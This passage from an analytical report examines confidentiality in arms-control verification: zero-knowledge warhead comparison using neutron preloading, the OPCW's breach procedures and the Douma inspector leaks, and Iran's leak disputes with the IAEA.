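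The OPCW faces a milder form of this problem. It owns its instruments, and a sample, unlike a warhead, can be divided. If a host disputes the result, laboratories can test another of the eight portions on different equipment.

### Comparing warheads without measuring the secret

Information barriers measure the secret and are then meant to hide it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) argued in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* that this leaves the barriers open to tampering and snooping, and proposed a method that never records the secret. They based it on the zero-knowledge proof, a technique from cryptography that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else. Researchers have also considered using such proofs to check AI training.

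Suppose Alice wants to prove to Bob that her two cups contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. If each cup holds 30, she secretly puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. He finds 100 in each, as Alice promised, but doesn't learn how many were in the cups.

In the warhead version, neutrons replace the marbles. Inspectors first need a reference warhead they believe is genuine, perhaps one they chose at random from a deployed missile. A machine fires neutrons through the reference warhead and the warhead under test, and an array of detectors behind each counts how many get through at each position. Before the test, the host secretly loads both arrays with the "negative" of the expected image. With three positions and an agreed total of 100, the numbers might be as follows.

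| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded by the host in advance | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Neutrons that pass through a genuine warhead | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Total the inspector sees | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The inspector sees a blank image whatever the warhead's design. If the test object is a fake with less material in the middle, 90 neutrons might get through at position 2 instead of 70. The total there would then be 120, and the inspector would know that something is wrong.

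The host could try to hide the fake by preparing a special array for it, with 10 at position 2 instead of 30. But the inspector decides at random which array goes behind which object. Half the time, the special array ends up behind the reference warhead and the total there is 80, while the total behind the fake is 120. The host therefore has a one-in-two chance of escaping detection in one round and a one-in-32 chance in all five. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50 per cent after the first round and 95 per cent after the fifth.

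Real neutron counts vary by chance, and that variation could leak information. A count that averages 70 typically varies by about the square root of 70, or eight. If the host loaded exactly 30 every time, an inspector could work out the 70 from the scatter in repeated totals. The host therefore must let the preload vary randomly in the same way. The total then varies by about the square root of 100, or ten, at every position, whatever the warhead contributes.

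The same randomness limits how small a difference the inspector can detect. Glaser's simulations used a maximum of 5,000 counts, for which the typical fluctuation is about 71, or 1.4 per cent. A smaller difference at a single position would be hard to distinguish from chance, though longer exposures or a pattern across several positions could reveal it.

The detectors do not need electronics. Each contains tiny droplets in a gel, and a neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. An inspector must never examine a loaded array before it has been used, because the negative image would reveal the secret. The inspector therefore cannot take an unused array home to check it, as would be useful with an information barrier, and relies instead on the random choice of arrays.

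### Experiments and objections

Glaser told Physics World that his group still had to find out whether anyone could tell a fresh bubble from a preloaded one. If so, an inspector could subtract the preloaded bubbles and see the warhead's image. The neutron source also had to be stable enough to expose both objects equally. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, a follow-up by Glaser, Barak and Goldston to their 2012 proposal, also described a practical system as a challenge still to be met.

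In 2016 a Princeton team reported the first physical test, using aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. Preloaded bubble detectors distinguished different arrangements of cubes and gave the expected blank result for matching ones. This was good evidence that the principle works on simple objects. A real warhead, however, emits neutrons of its own, and the host would have to position it very precisely. A slight misalignment could leave the outline of a part on the image, revealing a secret even if the host was honest.

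High-energy neutrons also pass through different isotopes of an element in similar numbers, so a host might replace weapons-grade plutonium with a lower grade without changing the image much. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a method that uses gamma rays to make particular isotopes emit a characteristic signal. The rays pass through the warhead and then strike a foil. Only the host knows the foil's composition, which disguises the result. The group tested the method in 2018 on stand-ins containing depleted uranium.

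Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) formally define proofs of this kind and distinguish apparatus that both sides trust from apparatus that they do not. The distinction matters because randomly swapping arrays does not protect the inspector against every rigged detector. A detector that always showed 100 bubbles, for example, would pass any object in either position. Inspectors would need to test some detectors on objects with no secrets, where they could see whether the counts changed as expected.

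A matching image also proves only that two objects are alike. If the reference warhead is a fake, an identical fake will pass every round. Choosing the reference from a deployed missile makes this less likely, because a country would be reluctant to arm its missiles with fakes just in case of an inspection. But the host then has to store that warhead for years, and the inspectors, who can't look inside it, have to make sure that nobody swaps it between visits.

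## Breaches at the OPCW: investigation, the Confidentiality Commission and the Douma leaks

Restricted software and sealed detectors keep some secrets from inspectors. Much other secret information goes into the OPCW's files, where employees with access can copy it or talk about it. Part IX of the Policy on Confidentiality explains what happens when an employee or a government discloses such information without permission. The best-known case concerns two OPCW inspectors who had worked on the investigation of a suspected chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma.

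### From an allegation to a report

Part IX covers two kinds of misconduct. A breach of confidentiality is any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information, regardless of intent or consequences. A violation of handling rules occurs when someone ignores procedures and so creates a clear risk of disclosure, even if no outsider sees the information. An inspector who leaves a plant's flow diagram in a taxi has probably committed a violation, and if the driver reads it, there is also a breach. The OPCW acknowledges that the two overlap considerably in practice.

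The Confidentiality Annex requires the Director-General to investigate if a state alleges a violation or if there is "sufficient indication" of one, meaning specific facts that support a reasonable belief that someone broke the rules. A state that complains should write to him and, if possible, specify what information got out, when and where, and what damage it expects.

The Director-General first conducts a preliminary review to see whether there is a prima facie case, meaning evidence that, if true, could lead a reasonable decision-maker to find a violation. If there isn't one, he may consult the state that complained or close the investigation and report why. If there is a case and it affects a state's interests, he tells the Executive Council that an investigation is under way, but he needs that state's consent to give the Council any details.

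The investigators can then examine files, interview staff in confidence, and take evidence from governments and from companies that governments nominate. They can also ask a government how it has handled OPCW information. They may not use coercion, and they must keep their work confidential, partly to protect employees who turn out to be innocent.

Before an investigation ends, the Director-General can take a suspected employee off certain work, block the employee's access to some information, stop the employee's pay or, in a serious case, suspend the employee. The employee must receive a registered letter with the reasons and any means of challenging the decision. If the suspect is a government, the Director-General can only ask it for an explanation and propose action to the Executive Council.

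He reports his findings in two versions. The full version goes to those directly involved, including the accused employee and any state that made the allegation. Any other state can ask for an edited version without the confidential details, and a summary goes into his annual report on confidentiality. The report must assess how serious a breach was, considering whether it was deliberate, what damage it did and whether anyone profited. If he finds no breach or violation, he must exonerate the accused. If an investigation takes more than three months, a progress report must go to everyone who will receive the full version except the people under investigation.

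The Director-General therefore decides whether there is a case, directs the inquiry, issues the findings and chooses the punishment. He can delegate the investigative work to a senior colleague, but the arrangement is still awkward when the leaked material suggests that his own organisation has made a mistake.

### Sanctions and immunity

The possible responses depend on who was responsible.

| Responsible party | Possible response |
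|---|---|
| Current employee | Discipline under the staff rules, which the employee may appeal |
| Former employee | Written censure, a ban on future OPCW employment, or loss of entitlements such as provident fund money |
| Person or firm outside the OPCW | Legal action by the state with jurisdiction |
| Government | A duty to explain its handling of the information and take legal action at home; possible referral to the Executive Council |

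The Director-General can combine the three sanctions against a former employee, and does not have to consult the Joint Disciplinary Committee first. None would have much effect on someone who has retired or found a better-paid job, unless that person still has money in the provident fund.

OPCW staff have immunity from prosecution for their official acts, and former staff may keep it for what they did while employed. The Director-General may consider waiving immunity only if the breach was serious and caused damage, and he has established who was responsible. He should first consult confidentially on which country could prosecute.

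Prosecution then depends on national law, because the OPCW has no criminal court. Under the policy, a state with jurisdiction "should" bring proceedings when the Director-General or an injured state asks, but the policy does not define an offence or set a penalty. A country with strict laws on its own official secrets may have none that clearly covers a foreign company's data held by an international organisation. If the suspect lives in a country outside the convention, the Director-General needs permission from the Executive Council or the Conference before encouraging that country to act.

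The policy is even more lenient with governments. A state that leaks another state's declaration has violated the convention, but Part IX sets no fine and does not suspend the state's right to receive confidential papers. The Executive Council can decide on further action, though the accused government may be a member of the Council.

### The Confidentiality Commission

A state dissatisfied with the Director-General's report can take its case to the Confidentiality Commission if consultations have failed. Each state party may nominate one citizen, and the Conference appoints 20 of the nominees for two years, four from each of the OPCW's five regions. They serve in a personal capacity and may not hold another post in the organisation. They should have backgrounds in relevant fields such as dispute resolution, the chemical industry, military security or international law.

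The commission can hear a dispute between a state and the OPCW about a breach, a dispute that the Conference refers to it, or one that two states agree to bring. A company whose secrets have leaked has to persuade its government to complain, and an employee who objects to a punishment must take the objection to another body.

The commission tries mediation first, usually through a committee of five members, one from each region. If this fails, it writes a report on the facts and recommends next steps. Decisions need consensus or, failing that, the votes of two-thirds of all members (14 of 20). The report isn't binding. Two states can agree in advance to accept the commission's ruling as binding, but the policy has no such option for a dispute between a state and the OPCW itself. If the commission concluded that the Secretariat had been careless with a state's information, the Secretariat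 would have no legal duty to accept the conclusion.

The commission is not publicly known to have decided any dispute. Its yearly report to the Conference must give the number of settlements it has mediated or arbitrated, so even a secret case should appear in that count. The commission has nevertheless kept working on its procedures. The Conference approved amended versions in 2004 and 2013, and the OPCW considered a further recommendation from the commission in 2022. The Deputy Director-General opened the commission's latest annual meeting on 29 October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025).

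States have little reason to use the Confidentiality Commission. A government that complains has to discuss the leaked secret with more people, and it can expect a recommendation but no compensation from the OPCW. It may prefer to raise the matter privately with the Director-General.

### The cylinders at Douma

On 7 April 2018, an attack in Douma, on the outskirts of Damascus, reportedly killed more than 40 people. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed sites they linked to its chemical weapons. Syria and its ally Russia denied using chemical weapons and accused insurgents of staging the attack, according to the news report *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds*.

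The OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission, which could determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon but not who. On 1 March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Important evidence included two yellow gas cylinders, one on a bed beneath a hole in the roof and the other on a balcony above another hole.

In mid-May, the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of academics and others who disputed the attack, posted on its website an engineering assessment of the cylinders by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020), an article sympathetic to the inspectors, quotes his conclusion that there was a "higher probability" that someone had placed both cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from aircraft. If he was right,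 the attack might have been staged.

The OPCW replied that Henderson's study concerned responsibility for the attack, which was outside the mission's mandate, and that it had told him to pass the study to a new team set up to identify perpetrators. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the mission had asked three outside experts in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy to assess the cylinders. It evidently regarded how the cylinders had landed as part of its work.

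The OPCW suspended Henderson and had him escorted from the building two days after the assessment appeared, shortly before his contract was due to end, according to Al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026). The website's author has written at length against the claim that the attack was staged. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, opened the formal investigation in July 2019, after a preliminary enquiry.

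### What the investigators found

The inquiry lasted until February 2020, well beyond the three months after which the policy calls for a progress report. The Deputy Director-General oversaw it, and investigators from outside the organisation did most of the work. They interviewed 29 people and examined emails and other electronic records. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls Henderson "Inspector A" and the second suspect "Inspector B". Inspector B was Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had helped to draft the mission's interim report and left the OPCW in August 2018.

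According to the evidence against Henderson, he contacted companies about an engineering study without authorisation in July 2018, and the mission's leader told him not to approach outsiders. The following month he enlisted university professors anyway, and led them to believe that the OPCW had officially engaged them. He later promised to share only open-source material, and obtained written permission from a senior official who did not know about the instruction. He met the professors twice while on leave, gave them a USB drive and exchanged drafts through his personal Gmail account. A forensic examination of the drive found documents and images that the OPCW had classified as Highly Protected, its top level. He had also shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

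The case against Whelan was weaker. After he left the OPCW, he continued to discuss Highly Protected information about Douma with its staff, some of whom did not need to know it. He knew of Henderson's assessment before it appeared online, although Henderson finished it months after Whelan left. He had also pointed a colleague to an article on the website that later published the assessment. In August 2019 he was still trying to persuade staff to join his challenge to the final report.

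The investigators concluded that each man had disclosed confidential information and broken the handling rules. But they could not establish who had sent the assessment to a website, the leak that prompted the investigation, and had insufficient evidence that either man had done it.

The OPCW nevertheless called the breaches by both men deliberate, premeditated and serious, largely because critics had used Henderson's assessment to attack its competence and credibility. This is hard to justify in Whelan's case, because he had not written the assessment and the investigators could not show that he had published it.

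The published report contains no sanctions or waiver of immunity. According to Al-bab, the OPCW censured both men. Whelan (2026) says the OPCW also barred him from working there again. For other staff, the OPCW introduced compulsory confidentiality training and an annual declaration that they understood their obligations. It also began to compare its rules with those of six other international organisations.

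### The breach and the tribunal

On the evidence of the published report, Henderson clearly broke the rules. Even if he believed the material on the drive was harmless, it was still a breach, because the definition disregards intention. His supporters dispute other parts of the OPCW's account, especially its claim that he was never a member of the mission and played only a minor supporting role. That dispute affects how much weight his assessment deserves, but even a member of the mission would not have been entitled to give classified images to a university.

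Whelan's position is more complicated, because some of his disclosures were to people who already knew the information or were entitled to it. *'Highly Protected'* (Maté, 2026), an article that supports the inspectors, reports that one allegation concerned two letters he sent to Arias, the Director-General, in March and April 2019. Arias needed to know what his staff had learned about Douma. Writing to him might have violated the rules on how to transmit classified papers, but it is hard to see it as a breach of confidentiality.

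Whelan also emailed two officials who had been with him when the mission consulted toxicologists in Germany in June 2018. He says he was trying to warn Arias by another route after failing to get a meeting. Arias had answered his letters in June 2019 by reminding him of his secrecy agreement. When the two officials passed on the August email, the chief of cabinet told them that the Director-General's instructions were not to engage with Whelan. Whelan learned of this reply only when the OPCW submitted it in the later court case.

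A stronger charge against Whelan concerns a meeting in Brussels in October 2019, which the 2020 report doesn't mention. A former OPCW official called "Alex", whom Al-bab identifies as Whelan, presented internal emails, messages and draft reports there to a sympathetic panel. WikiLeaks began publishing OPCW documents the following month. If Al-bab is right, the meeting was a clear breach under Part IX, because the panel had no authority to see the material.

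*Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, a critique of the OPCW's findings, argues that in most countries a duty to expose the cover-up of a crime would override an OPCW secrecy agreement. Part IX contains no such exception. A national court might recognise one if it ever tried an inspector, but it would first want evidence of the cover-up. Arias, speaking for the OPCW, told member states that the two men were not whistleblowers but individuals who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence".

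Whelan challenged his punishment before the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal in Geneva, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The tribunal ruled for him in late 2025, but the ruling attracted little attention until the end of April 2026. According to Al-bab, the judges agreed that the OPCW had denied him due process and awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had originally sought.

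Whelan says the tribunal ordered the OPCW to reverse its decision to sanction him. Al-bab thought the tribunal also appeared to want the 2020 report withdrawn, though the report was still on the OPCW's website in May 2026. Whelan's narrower reading seems more likely, because such a tribunal mainly reviews decisions about individual employees. No similar ruling for Henderson appears to be public.

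Whelan describes the ruling as a vindication of the inspectors. Al-bab replies that the case was about disciplinary procedure and did not consider whether Whelan was right about Douma. An unfair procedure also doesn't prove that he kept the OPCW's secrets. But the OPCW can punish a breach only if the punishment survives an appeal, and it lost this one more than five years after the original decision. The 2020 report said that Whelan "refused to cooperate", but in Al-bab's account he answered the investigators with questions about their procedure and the scope of the inquiry. Those questions look more reasonable since the judgment.

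### Whether the Douma findings were sound

The final report omitted the opinion of the military toxicologists in Germany and did not mention that the mission had consulted them, which is the inspectors' main scientific complaint. According to Maté, the toxicologists told the mission that the deaths did not match chlorine poisoning. Victims had apparently collapsed quickly in piles, without escaping, and had foamed heavily at the mouth. Whelan adds that the levels of certain chlorinated chemicals in samples from the site were no higher than in the natural environment.

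An earlier dispute concerned the interim report of July 2018. A Closer Look on Syria's *Leaked OPCW email* reproduces a message of 22 June in which a member of the mission protested that an edited draft misrepresented the facts by omitting some of them. The OPCW says that Whelan, after voicing concerns, confirmed in writing that he and the other drafters agreed with the version it released. Both accounts can be true, because the protest was about a draft rather than the released version.

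The OPCW responds that neither man had seen all the evidence. In the last seven months of the investigation, most of them after Whelan had left, the mission did the bulk of its analysis, examined many witness interviews and received the laboratory results. Henderson did not have access to the outside experts' work on the cylinders, so his assessment might have been wrong even if it was a fair reading of the evidence he had.

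Al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) concluded that the leaked papers disproved the claim that managers had doctored the draft, and cast doubt on the claim that managers had systematically ignored their staff. The papers did confirm a dispute with one employee. A later Al-bab article adds that Whelan's original draft listed a non-chemical incident as only one possible explanation of the deaths and did not rule out a chemical attack. The final report addressed most of the material the interim report had left out.

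The toxicologists' opinion is the important exception. According to Maté, the OPCW complained in its case against Whelan that his letters contained Highly Protected information from toxicologists that was "not included in the Final Report". Maté calls this an admission of censorship. The complaint confirms that the OPCW left the opinion out, but it does not show why, or whether the toxicologists were right.

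The team responsible for identifying perpetrators published its own findings in January 2023, attributing the attack to at least one Syrian air force helicopter. It consulted another toxicologist, who found the symptoms broadly consistent with chlorine in very high concentrations. Maté objects that this expert considered only selected witness accounts and did not address the foaming visible in videos.

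The 2023 findings make a staged attack considerably less likely, though they came from the same organisation and so are not fully independent. They do not excuse the mission's failure to say in 2019 that some experts doubted chlorine as the cause of death, and to explain why it still considered chlorine likely. Whelan says that his letter to Arias was about bias in the investigation and did not dispute that an attack might have happened. That narrower complaint is reasonable, even if the OPCW's conclusion was correct.

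### Whose secrets came out

The Douma papers were mainly the OPCW's internal work: an employee's calculations, emails between colleagues, draft reports and expert opinions. They revealed no known military or industrial secret of Syria, the inspected state. The Syrian government had good reason to welcome them because they appeared to support its denial. Witnesses and outside experts were most at risk from such leaks, and the OPCW withholds their names to protect them from retaliation and pressure.

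The case therefore shows more about how the OPCW treats dissent than about how well it protects a factory's secrets. The confidentiality rules made it easy to punish an employee for revealing an expert's opinion and hard for outsiders to find out why a report had omitted it. Al-Bab, which is largely unsympathetic to the inspectors, concedes that the lack of transparency left the OPCW open to suspicion. An anonymous summary of the toxicologists' view would have let readers judge the disagreement without endangering anyone.

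An inspector gave Highly Protected files to outsiders on a USB drive, and investigators reconstructed this only afterwards. They never identified the person who sent his assessment to the website. The same methods would have worked for a chemical company's process flow diagram, and censuring the inspector would not have undone the damage to the company.

Some of the OPCW's leaks may have involved governments. On 26 April 2019, before Henderson's assessment appeared online, Russia sent the OPCW a letter whose points about the cylinders closely resembled his, according to Al-bab. The resemblance suggests that Russia had seen the assessment, but Russian specialists could have reached similar conclusions from photographs.

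A year earlier, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had read publicly from a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury. The laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and he used this to suggest that the poison was not a Novichok agent. The policy allows the Director-General to investigate a government for such a disclosure and take the matter to the Executive Council, but the immediate problem was that millions of people had heard a misleading extract. To correct it, the OPCW had to reveal part of its own testing procedure. It explained a few days later that the BZ came from a control sample, which it had included to check the laboratory's work.

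## Disputes over leaks at the IAEA: Iran's complaints and the agency's replies

The Douma papers embarrassed the OPCW but contained no factory's secrets. Iran makes a more serious accusation against the IAEA, that it passed on information that helped Israel bomb nuclear plants and kill scientists. The agency denies this, and in 2025 it accused Iran of collecting confidential agency documents.

### From the letter of 2005 to the note of 2021

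Iran dates the dispute from a letter that the agency circulated as INFCIRC/657, *Communication dated 12 September 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005). Iran complained that Western media always obtained the agency's reports before the Board met. It also asked the agency to protect confidential information when writing those reports, and to bear in mind "the potential threat of armed attacks against nuclear facilities". Iran made this security argument almost twenty years before Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants.

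The dispute resumed in December 2020, when Reuters obtained a confidential IAEA report on Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. The report covered Iran's plan to install three more cascades of an advanced centrifuge, according to Press TV's *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info* (2020). Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharibabadi, threatened legal action. He argued that the agency's reports on Iran and all letters between Iran and the agency were confidential, according to IRNA's *Iran to legally pursue leak of IAEA confidential report, envoy says*.

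Two months later he sent the note that the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/954. Much of it concerns how the agency writes and distributes its reports. Iran objected to the amount of technical detail in them, to their publication without its consent, and to a restricted website that it said had more than 1,000 users. It also objected to the informal technical briefings that agency staff gave on its programme, and claimed that the UN Security Council released reports before the Board had decided to publish them.

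Iran blamed the press leaks on the website, or on governments with access to it, and did not accuse inspectors of talking to journalists. This is plausible, because a diplomat who wants to pressure Iran has a reason to show a report to a journalist, and the agency would struggle to identify the leaker among a thousand readers.

The complaint about former officials is weaker. Iran named only Olli Heinonen, who once headed the Department of Safeguards and has often commented on Iran's programme since he left the agency in 2010. Iran said it had complained about him repeatedly, most recently on 7 December 2020, but the note does not identify any confidential fact he disclosed. A former official can say much about a nuclear programme from published reports and general expertise, so Iran would have to show that a particular statement drew on something he learned only through his job.

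### Thirteen proposals and what followed

The note ends with thirteen proposals, some of which would require little of the agency. Iran wanted urgent talks with the Secretariat and asked that its officials be allowed to visit and see how the agency guarded Iranian information. It also asked for regular briefings to the Board and the General Conference, and a section on confidentiality in the agency's annual report.

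Other proposals dealt with breaches. Iran asked for a procedure for complaints about current and former staff, and for an investigation of Heinonen, including whether former officials could still open the website. It wanted the agency to remind governments of their duty to protect the information they received, and to look into possible violations. It also proposed a Confidentiality Commission, modeled on the OPCW's, to monitor the agency's protection of secrets and settle disputes. The OPCW's commission is not publicly known to have decided a dispute, so a copy of it might have changed little.

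The remaining proposals would have restricted the reports. Iran wanted the agency to mark them "confidential", send them only to Board members, leave out details of the verification results, and publish them only if Iran agreed.

In October 2021 a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation said that the release of confidential information had become routine. He warned that Iran would review its dealings with the IAEA unless this stopped, but said work under the safeguards agreement would continue (IRNA, *Iran urges IAEA to halt disclosure about confidential information*, 2021). In 2025 the agency still cited the two Board papers of 1997 when describing its confidentiality regime.

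Leaks to the press also continued. Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) covered the agency's report of 31 May 2025 the same day. Cyprus Mail (2026) described the report of 27 February 2026 before the Board had met to discuss it.

These leaks often bring publication forward by only a few days. The Board released the 12 November 2025 report after eight days and the 4 June 2026 report after six. A more secure website would therefore have made little difference to what the world learned about Iran's programme, and Iran's underlying disagreement is with the Board's decision to publish.

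Iran, too, has sometimes released safeguards information without waiting for the Board. In a public note of 3 June 2025, the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it quoted costs and inspection counts from the Safeguards Implementation Report for 2024 to show how much access it had granted. The public normally receives only part of that report. Of 682 inspections that year in the 32 states with a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol in force, 493 were in Iran. A government may reveal facts about itself, but by publishing these figures, Iran also disclosed that the other 31 states had 189 inspections between them.

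### Agency documents in Iranian hands

In January 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that some of the papers showed that Iranian officials had confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006. The officials annotated the reports and discussed how to answer the agency's questions, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived. They said they had obtained the reports through "intelligence methods".

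David Albright, a former weapons inspector, told the Journal that this would let Iran admit what the agency already knew, volunteer what its inspectors were likely to find, and better hide the rest. He called the matter a serious breach of the agency's internal security (Israel Hayom, 2022).

Iran's foreign minister dismissed the story as Zionist lies. Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, then published some of the documents, with translations. Iran International, a Persian-language news channel based in London, reported that papers dated 2004 referred to confidential IAEA material "obtained by intelligence measures". AIJAC, an Australian group that supports Israel, suggested that Iran had either stolen the material or received it from someone inside the agency.

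Israeli intelligence chose which papers to show the press, which is a reason for some caution about the story. But if the papers are genuine, Iran had secret agency files at about the time it first complained that the agency could not keep secrets.

The agency made a similar accusation against Iran on 31 May 2025, reporting "conclusive evidence" that Iran had actively collected and analysed the agency's highly confidential documents. The agency said this raised serious concerns about Iran's willingness to cooperate and could undermine its work in Iran. Iran called the accusation slander without proof and demanded that the agency withdraw it.

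On 9 June the Director General, Rafael Grossi, said that the matter dated back "a few years". A reporter asked whether these were Iranian documents that Israel had seized and given to the agency. Grossi said no, and that the agency received documents from member states and wrote its own assessments of documents and equipment (NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*). It is unclear from his answer whether he meant the papers from 2004 to 2006 or a later batch. He described them only in general terms, so outsiders cannot judge how damaging the loss was.

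The type of document matters. The Director General's reports on Iran are hardly secret from Iran, but an internal assessment could show which of Iran's explanations the inspectors doubted, and a document from another government could help Iran identify an informant.

The agency's duty to protect such sources also creates a problem for the suspected state. In its note of 3 June 2025, Iran complained that the agency had raised new claims about uranium metal and neutron sources without giving it the supporting documents. It also said the assessment relied on fabricated material from Israel. Iran has a fair point that it cannot easily rebut evidence it has not seen, but the agency would soon lose its sources if it gave their documents to the state they concern.

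### Iran's counter-claim

On 8 June 2025 Iran's intelligence minister, Esmaeil Khatib, announced that his agents had obtained a large collection of secret Israeli documents (Alfoneh's *Spy War* reviews the Iranian coverage). Two days later the Fars news agency, citing an Iranian intelligence source, claimed the documents proved that the IAEA had passed Iran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence through secret channels, along with the names of scientists who were later assassinated. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran* repeated the claim abroad.

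The documents that Iranian media published on 12 June did not support so serious a charge. They included a request from Israel's ambassador to the agency, Merav Zafary-Odiz, for an immediate meeting with Grossi on 10 May 2016, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025). Grossi was then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. He became head of the IAEA only in December 2019, so the request cannot show that the agency gave Israel anything.

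Two Israeli outlets reached a similar view. Israel Hayom (2025) found no concrete evidence in the documents, and Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* described them as mainly the ambassador's personal correspondence. Both outlets have an obvious national interest, but readers can check the dates themselves.

Iran's intelligence ministry also said the documents showed that Israel had sent false reports to international bodies, which repeated them almost word for word (Press TV (2025)). If true, this would be a failure to check evidence but not a leak, because the information went from Israel to the agency. In September 2025 an Iranian documentary also claimed that Israel had spied on Grossi and obtained personal photographs of him, according to The New Arab's *Iran says it has documents linked to Israel nuclear programme*. This claim is somewhat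 at odds with the idea that he was already working for Israel.

Grossi said that the material Iran claimed to have seized from Israel "seems to refer" to Israel's Soreq Nuclear Research Center, AP reported. The IAEA monitors Soreq, though not Israel's better-known reactor site at Dimona. Details of a site under IAEA monitoring therefore seem to have reached a hostile government without any leak from the IAEA. Similar details about Iranian sites could have reached Israel from Iranian sources.

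### Did leaks help the attackers?

Iran had linked the agency to killings long before 2025. In January 2012 a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, an official at Natanz. Iran's deputy ambassador told the UN Security Council there was a strong suspicion that the killers had used the agency's interviews with scientists and the council's sanctions lists.

In March 2007 the Security Council's Resolution 1747 included a sanctions list that named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a senior defence scientist, and stated that Iran had refused the IAEA's request to interview him. Attackers killed him near Tehran in November 2020. The list also named Fereydoun Abbasi, who survived a bomb in 2010 and died in an Israeli attack in June 2025. Because the list was public, their killers did not need a leak to learn that these men mattered, and the entry on Fakhrizadeh may have drawn attention to him. An agency can therefore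 put a scientist at risk by naming him in order to question him, even if it follows its own rules.

In September 2012 Abbasi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, suggested that saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. He said that explosives had cut the power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant on 17 August, and that inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit the next morning. But the request came after the explosion, so it could not have helped anyone plan the attack. Inspectors might also have had an ordinary reason to visit.

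The accusations became more specific after Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. The war lasted 12 days and, by Iran International's count, killed 11 senior nuclear scientists. Fars had made its claim about leaked names three days before the war. In its formal note of 3 June, Iran had accused Israel of assassinations and sabotage, and the agency of trusting Israeli evidence, but did not allege that the agency had given Israel any names.

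In November 2025 Mohammad Eslami, by then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Israel's first target had been the plant that produced fuel for the Tehran research reactor, and that only the IAEA had known about the plant (Sputnik's *Iranian Official Accuses IAEA of Tipping Israel Off About Nuclear Sites* (2025)). Grossi called accusations of this kind "lies" and said that the attacked sites were publicly known, according to The Jerusalem Post.

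If Eslami meant the Fuel Plate Fabrication Plant at Isfahan, Grossi is right, because the agency's published reports had named it for years. This weakens the charge of a secret leak but somewhat supports Iran's older complaint about publication. An Israeli planner could have learned of the plant from a report the Board released without Iran's consent. Israel also had satellites, agents in Iran and the 2018 archive, so nobody can tell from the attack alone which source it used.

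A new enrichment plant at Isfahan offers a better test. Iran told the agency about it on 12 June 2025, the day before the war. The agency planned a visit at once but cancelled it when the attacks began, and a year later it still did not know exactly where the plant was. In February 2026 Iran said that this plant had also been attacked. If Israel or the United States targeted it, they must have learned its location from someone other than the agency. They could also have hit it by chance while bombing something nearby.

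No published document shows that the agency gave information to an attacker. A leak could still have occurred, since a competent intelligence service would hide one. But Iran has named possible leaks and pointed to later attacks without publishing anything that connects them.

Iranian officials also blame the agency for giving a justification for the war. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. According to Stickings (2025), Grossi replied that his warnings "could never be conceived as a justification" for war. This dispute is about what the agency said openly, so it would exist even if the agency had kept every secret. Public criticism soon mixed the two charges. The hardline newspaper Kayhan accused Grossi of ties to Israel's Mossad and called for his execution if he entered Iran. The Jerusalem Post noted that officials did not publicly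 endorse this. France, Germany and Britain condemned the threats against him on 30 June 2025.

### Access after the bombing

The agency stopped inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The agency replied that a national law could not suspend the safeguards agreement, but offered to discuss new inspection arrangements that took account of Iran's security concerns (IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025)).

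Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement on procedures in Cairo on 9 September. Iran promised a report on the bombed plants and their nuclear material "at the earliest possible time", but did not deliver it. By 11 November, Iran had counted 11 inspections since the end of August, all at plants that the attacks had not hit. That day it told the agency that any cooperation depended on its Supreme National Security Council.

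On 20 November the Board demanded information on Iran's enriched uranium, including its locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

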